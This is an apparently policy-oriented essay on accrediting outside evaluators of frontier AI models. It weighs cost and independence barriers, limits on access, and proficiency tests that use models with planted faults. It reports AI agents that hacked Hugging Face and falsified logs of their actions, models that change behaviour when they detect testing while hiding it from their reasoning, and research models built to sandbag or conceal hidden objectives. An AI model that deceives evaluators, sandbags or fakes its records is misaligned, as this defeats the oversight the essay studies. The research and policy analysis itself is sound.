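An accreditation fee of $50,000 would take about 8% of the budget of a non-profit evaluator with three staff and $600,000, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a firm that earns $100 million. If the rules also required $10 million of liability cover and insurers charged 2% of that, the $200,000 premium would take another third of the non-profit's budget. A university might cover an academic under its own policy, though its lawyers could decide that one study isn't worth the risk of a lawsuit from a developer.

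Independence rules can have a similar effect. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees counts as a threat to its independence. An evaluator with equal-sized clients would need at least seven to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. A large accounting firm would easily stay below even 10% because most of its income comes from elsewhere, and the rule would not affect a non-profit funded by grants.

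Rules about personal ties could also exclude people who are hard to replace. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, is married to someone who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, whose staff took part in the investigation, says that it accepts no money from frontier developers and that the appointment came after the investigation ended. Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees join an audit as specialists with a narrow task, but not lead it.

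Requiring a security clearance for every biological or nuclear test would exclude people by nationality. American clearances normally go only to citizens, and an applicant needs a government agency or contractor as a sponsor. The rule would shut out most researchers in Europe, India and Kenya, along with many foreign graduate students at American universities. Developers release their models worldwide, so testers who know how people use them in Nairobi may notice problems that a cleared team in Virginia would miss.

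India has a domestic route to one kind of accreditation. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board, shows that the board already checks applicants against ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for organisations that certify companies' AI management. Those organisations judge whether a company has sound procedures. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* distinguishes that from showing that a particular system behaves as its owner claims, so the accreditation would not establish that an Indian firm can test a frontier model.

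Degree requirements are less common in these proposals. Brundage and colleagues would recruit graduate students, and the EU code calls for expertise without specifying how an evaluator must have acquired it. The accountants' package contains the clearest barrier of this kind. Umesh (2026) notes in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that SOC 2 is a framework for licensed CPAs. A self-taught tester could work on such an examination but could not sign the opinion.

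People who study harms to particular communities may find that no credential exists in their subject. A disability group might know better than any laboratory how a benefits chatbot misleads deaf users. Brundage and colleagues list only technical and security endorsements, although they want audits to cover social harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. The programme could add a specialty for this work, or it could let affected groups define the tests while others handle the statistics.

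The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, a problem that stricter certification of auditors would not have fixed.

### Why some of the hurdles belong

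An evaluator with deep access could leak a model, a company's secrets or instructions for making a weapon. In biology, even publishing the test questions and answers can be dangerous. The NTIA, an American agency that advises the president on telecommunications, considers protecting sensitive information one reason to certify auditors, along with independence and expertise. A small non-profit that can't afford secure computers should not hold a copy of a frontier model, even if its staff are talented.

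Each requirement can be limited to the risk it addresses, though. A clearance makes sense for someone who handles classified information, but not for a colleague who checks the statistics. A tester could work on the developer's secure machines instead of buying similar ones. Insurance makes sense if an evaluator's mistake could injure people who would otherwise get no compensation, and a government could pool the cost for small evaluation groups.

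Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* calls for compulsory training and credentials as a "floor" of competence that would stop auditors from undercutting each other with ever cheaper and weaker work. This would exclude people who don't know how to run a valid test, but it would do less about those who know how and choose not to, like many of Gujarat's well-qualified auditors.

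Brundage and colleagues would let unaccredited people do limited jobs, such as technical analysis, under an accredited lead. This would give newcomers experience and keep rare skills available. But the lead auditor could ignore the unaccredited contributors. A non-profit that found a serious danger while working for a large accounting firm might have no right to publish it.

### Testing without a credential

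Researchers can also test the public version of a model on their own initiative, but most developers' terms forbid bypassing the safeguards. Researchers who try may lose their accounts or be sued. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers adopt a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith research. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to protect researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. To qualify, a researcher would have to report flaws responsibly, avoid stealing or misusing sensitive information, and obey other laws. Protection would depend on the researcher's conduct, and if the developer disagreed that the researcher had complied, an arbitrator or court could decide afterwards. Companies could make these promises now, without a law, as many already do for people who look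 for ordinary software flaws.

The EU code already includes a version of this. Signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to their models after release, and may not retaliate against them for testing the models or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data or use their findings to threaten anyone. A developer can normally delay publication for no more than 30 working days. However, the developer sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so the code may not help researchers the developer rejects.

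A developer monitoring its traffic has trouble telling a researcher from a criminal, since both may ask the model for the same forbidden instructions. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted organisations vouch for researchers, or giving suspended users a fair appeal. If universities do the vouching, researchers without a university affiliation are shut out again. Anyone could appeal, but a researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting.

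Protecting auditors could also leave an injured person with nobody to sue, if the law shielded an auditor who carelessly approved a model and the developer could escape liability by pointing to the audit. Brundage and colleagues would write the safe harbour to prevent this. They would also make it conditional on following established best practices, which their proposed oversight body could help define. If those practices came to include holding a certificate, unaccredited researchers would lose the protection meant for them.

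Even a broad safe harbour would not give researchers deeper access to a model. They could attack the public version without fear of a ban, but could not require the developer to supply a version without safeguards or let its staff answer questions.

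## How testing frontier models differs from licensed work

An electrician may have hundreds of customers a year, few of whom can judge the wiring. An evaluator of frontier models has only a few possible customers, and each employs people who know its own models better than the evaluator does. The evaluator also can't start work until the customer gives access to the model. These differences make some of licensing's usual failures less likely and others worse.

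### Expert customers and harm to outsiders

The buyers in Akerlof's used-car market needed protection because they couldn't judge quality. A developer can judge an evaluator more easily, by giving it a model with weaknesses the developer's staff have already found and checking whether it finds them too. Evaluators would also struggle to use a licence to raise their prices while testing is voluntary, because developers could choose not to hire them. That makes rent-seeking less likely than it was among Virginia's lawyers, though a law that requires an outside report, as Illinois's will from 2028, gives evaluators more bargaining power.

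Evaluators have so few customers that developers are more likely to capture them. An evaluator who offends one developer may lose access to some of the most important models in the world, while a dentist who offends one patient has hundreds more. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), California Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law on registering AI auditors, recalls hearing evaluators say that they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in". This account is second-hand, but evaluators have published similar admissions themselves.

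The case for licensing plumbers, and perhaps evaluators, is stronger because bad work can harm people other than the client. But this also weakens discipline, because licensing boards rely on complaints, and the victims of an attack would probably never learn that a tester had missed the warning signs a year earlier.

Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves in industries where a failure could hurt many outsiders, such as aviation and nuclear power. They recommend that governments take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests and leave checks on company procedures to private auditors under public oversight. They compared what governments do in nine industries but didn't measure which approach works best. Still, a government worried about private evaluators can hire its own, which they think might take hundreds of staff in the United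 States or the European Union.

### Access depends on the developer

A newly licensed evaluator would still need a developer to supply the model, the records and people to explain them, whereas a newly licensed surgeon can operate on any patient who agrees. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as choosing when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and says effective assessments should provide "only the minimum information necessary".

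The outside evaluators who tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 never had access to the final version. According to a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a reliable judgement would require testing that version and letting the evaluators do their own fine-tuning (extra training to draw out a model's abilities).

The most detailed account of an evaluator's working conditions is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It covers an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. The three had planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice.

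OpenAI set the range of dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. The agreed scope left out the company's safeguards and its response to the incident. The investigators also couldn't run the internal model most involved, and OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received a fuller set of 1,196. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Their qualifications were the same on every visit, but by the third they had more time and evidence. METR rightly praised OpenAI for sharing so much, since nothing obliged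 the company to invite anyone back.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires letting outsiders run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR credits the depth of its access in one project with letting it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed.

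That project assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company shared its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, and none could veto the public report. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned the removals only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment.

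METR attributes these choices partly to its need for good relations with the companies. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they admit this affected how they drafted and redacted it. They stand by their conclusions in both reports. METR relies on donations, so replacing developers' fees with a levy would not have removed this pressure. The factories in Gujarat, by contrast, had to accept whichever auditor the researchers assigned.

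Investigators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" over sensitive information and denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. The three accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that this communication was part of his job.

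A licence would not solve any of these problems unless it came with a right of access, and it could make one of them worse. A developer that had shown an evaluator very little could still cite the evaluator's licence as proof of a thorough test.

### A small pool of people

The Frontier Model Forum says that few experts can both draw out a model's abilities and judge what those abilities mean in a field such as biosecurity. Many of the people who can do this work have worked for both AI developers and outside evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. In 2025 Korbak was at the British government's AI Security Institute and Balesni was at Apollo Research, and both later joined OpenAI. Nobody appears to have published a count of such moves, so it is hard to say how common they are.

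When staff move between AI developers and evaluators, the evaluators gain inside knowledge but may be lenient towards a future employer. Strict limits on these moves, or long entry requirements, could leave too few people to do the tests. Excluding people is therefore a more serious danger in AI evaluation than in hairdressing, where a strict licence still leaves thousands of practitioners.

Disciplining evaluators would be harder too, since suspending one of three competent organisations would be as awkward as closing one of the four large accounting firms. Placing evaluators inside companies, as Amodei proposes, could also make them less independent. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, calls it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo expects that evaluators who join the staff for drinks every Friday will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.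 Evaluators who stay outside avoid these friendships but see less, and the Hugging Face investigation suggests that seeing less can have serious consequences.

### Methods that stop working

Evaluators have often read a model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, for signs that it knows it is being tested. In Transluce's experiment, older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised who was asking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer show this in their reasoning, although their behaviour still changes. A tester who had learned the method on older models might find no such signs in a newer one and wrongly conclude that it didn't know it was being tested.

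The unit of assessment is also changing. METR's early reports mostly covered a single model around the time of its release, but METR now considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising for some risks. A licensing exam for AI evaluators that took three years to update, as America's engineering exams did, would test methods that evaluators had already abandoned. Credentialism is therefore more likely here than in slower-moving trades. Grandfathering would also do more damage, because an exempt practitioner's skills could be out of date within a year or two.

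If the rules don't reward years of experience, rapid change does make a lasting cartel harder to maintain, because established evaluators lose part of their lead whenever the methods change. Some of the necessary knowledge changes slowly, including statistics, experimental design and the subjects of AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that covers independence, access and transparency. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

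### AI systems that do the testing

Investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not read all the transcripts because many contained millions of words or word fragments. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", and checked what they could by hand. One automated search for places where the hackers' agents had faked the record of their own actions found 96 but missed several that the investigators knew about.

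The investigators depended on OpenAI for their tools as well as their evidence. Their analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had been involved in the incident. OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free use, raised their rate limit tenfold, and turned off safeguards that had been blocking their work.

A licence for individuals is weaker evidence of an evaluation's quality when AI agents do most of the work. The result depends on which model the evaluator uses, how the evaluator instructs it and how carefully someone checks the output. An exam that bans these tools would poorly predict how well people evaluate with them, but scores would partly reflect the tools if the exam allowed them.

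Automation could reduce exclusion by letting three people do work that once needed thirty. But the price of computing could itself become a barrier, since $400,000 is two-thirds of the yearly budget of the three-person non-profit in the accreditation example. A rule that a licence holder must sign off every automated test might also protect licence holders' incomes without improving the tests.

Automation might reduce failures of discipline more than any other failure. Agents can leave a complete log of what they tried, and a second evaluator can rerun them on the same model with little staff time. A regulator checking whether a biologist asked the right questions in an interview has much less evidence.

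### Telling a good evaluator from a poor one

The hardest difference to deal with is that it is hard to tell afterwards which AI evaluators did good work. Medical researchers could compare doctors' exam scores with their patients' deaths, but the outcome that matters in AI evaluation may be a disaster that almost never happens.

Suppose one evaluator misses 1 serious hazard in 100 and another misses 3. A regulator wants to tell them apart from their records, and will accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference between two equally good evaluators and a 20% risk of overlooking a real one. The standard formula for the number of evaluations it needs from each is:

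n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 760

The first two numbers come from the two accepted risks. The middle bracket measures how much chance affects the results, and the last bracket measures the gap between the evaluators. In 760 evaluations, the better evaluator would miss about 8 hazards and the worse one about 23.

No evaluator will have a record that long. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with developers. At that pace, 760 evaluations would take more than 170 years. After 15 evaluations, the better evaluator in the example would have an 86% chance of a perfect record, and the worse one still a 63% chance.

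Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if every model contains a serious hazard and someone eventually discovers every hazard that an evaluator misses. If only one model in ten contained a hazard, the regulator would need about 7,600 evaluations from each evaluator.

A proficiency test avoids the wait. Examiners give evaluators cases to which only the examiners know the answers, such as models with planted faults. They can choose faults difficult enough to separate good evaluators from poor ones. If one evaluator finds 70% of the faults and another finds 90%, then by the same formula, only about 60 cases each are needed to tell them apart.

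### What laboratories do

American federal law already generally requires medical laboratories that perform anything beyond the simplest tests on patients' samples to join an approved proficiency scheme. For most substances, the scheme sends each laboratory five samples three times a year. The laboratory must handle them as it handles patients' samples, and may not compare answers with other laboratories or send the samples elsewhere. To pass, it usually needs to get four of the five right, or all five for blood groups. A laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose permission to perform that test.

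Each person who reads cervical smears for signs of cancer takes a yearly test, normally on ten slides, and fails if they call even one serious abnormality normal. Laboratories that test materials or drinking water can seek accreditation under an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. Under that standard, they should compare their results with other laboratories' or join a proficiency scheme.

A laboratory tested on 15 samples a year takes four years to reach 60, so a single round can catch only gross incompetence. The larger weakness is that laboratories know which samples are tests. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) describes an American government study that disguised test samples as patients' urine samples from drug treatment clinics. Among the 13 laboratories, error rates on samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers concluded that laboratories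 took more care with samples they knew were tests.

An evaluator could also face a disguised test if a developer or government included a doctored model in an ordinary commission. The test would measure carefulness as well as skill, but the developer would have to keep it secret and might prefer to warn an evaluator it liked.

### Searching for planted faults

AI researchers have begun to run experiments that resemble proficiency tests. In an auditing game at Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. They wrote fictional documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score an AI's answers during training. One such flaw was favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also began to exploit others, as though its aim were to please the reward model rather than the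 user.

Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. The result suggests that access matters, but only one team had restricted access, so nobody can separate the effect of access from that team's skill.

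In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether investigators could spot models that deliberately underperform. Some of their five models hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password, which let the examiners confirm that the ability was there. The others were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

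The investigators spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly. They missed a model that was hiding its ability and wrongly judged that all three harmless ones were hiding theirs. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer brought out the hidden ability in every model that had one. It also improved some harmless models, so it worked better for removing the problem than for identifying which models had it. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, including those in a practice game, can't establish a detection rate.

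The experiment still shows why a proficiency test needs to include harmless models as well as faulty ones. An evaluator who reported a fault in every model would score 100% on a test that contained only faulty models, but would be useless to a developer deciding what to release.

The largest experiment replaced human investigators with an AI agent. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to disclose it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 investigations in all. No group of human auditors could complete that many, and a person who has learned a model's hidden behaviour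 can't be tested on that model again.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat. The best tool, which used a second AI system to write many varied prompts, raised that to 58%. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings sometimes helped but did worse than the best prompting tools, which complicates the lesson of the earlier game. One tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Current agents are much more capable than Haiku 4.5, so they would probably find more.

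Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent then ignored or misread. This matters for any scheme that judges evaluators by their methods, as California's criteria for IVOs partly will, because an applicant could submit an excellent tool and still use it badly.

AuditBench would need changes before it could serve as an exam for evaluators. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and any correct guess counted as success. None of the 56 models is harmless. They also repeat the same 14 behaviours, so they provide far fewer than 56 independent cases. The models and answers are public, which is useful for research but would let a candidate study them in advance.

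### Why planted faults can mislead

An evaluator who does well on planted faults may still miss real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it in ways that investigators can often detect. A fault that emerged gradually from ordinary training might leave no such trace. Investigators in a proficiency test also know the kinds of faults examiners tend to plant, while the evaluator of a new model may be looking for one that nobody has imagined.

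The agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Its average success across the tools was 51.3% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% on models that had learned from examples and had received the stronger training. An evaluator could therefore pass or fail depending on which kind of model the examiners chose, and nobody knows which kind is closer to a dangerous frontier model.

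Real faults might sometimes be easier to find than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models' reasoning contained no scheming for an investigator to notice. A model that decided on its own to hide an ability might reveal the plan in its reasoning. But it might also adapt to the investigator's questions, making it harder to catch.

A proficiency test is therefore better at identifying poor evaluators than good ones. Someone who can't find a behaviour that examiners planted in a model probably shouldn't assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Passing shows that an evaluator can find known kinds of fault, which is more than a degree or years of experience can show.

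The labour required would limit how often anyone could run such tests. Taylor and colleagues' investigators had 32 person-hours per model in the first phase of the main game. At that rate, 60 models would take 1,920 hours, or about a year of one person's work. That is too much to ask of every individual, but a large organisation could spread the work over several years, and an AI agent could do it far faster.

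The examiners would also need models worth testing on. Taylor and colleagues, and Sheshadri and colleagues in their main results, used versions of Llama 3.3, an openly available model from 2024 much weaker than today's frontier models. To plant a fault in a current frontier model, examiners would usually need the developer's permission to train it, and the developer would then know what its future evaluators would face in the exam.
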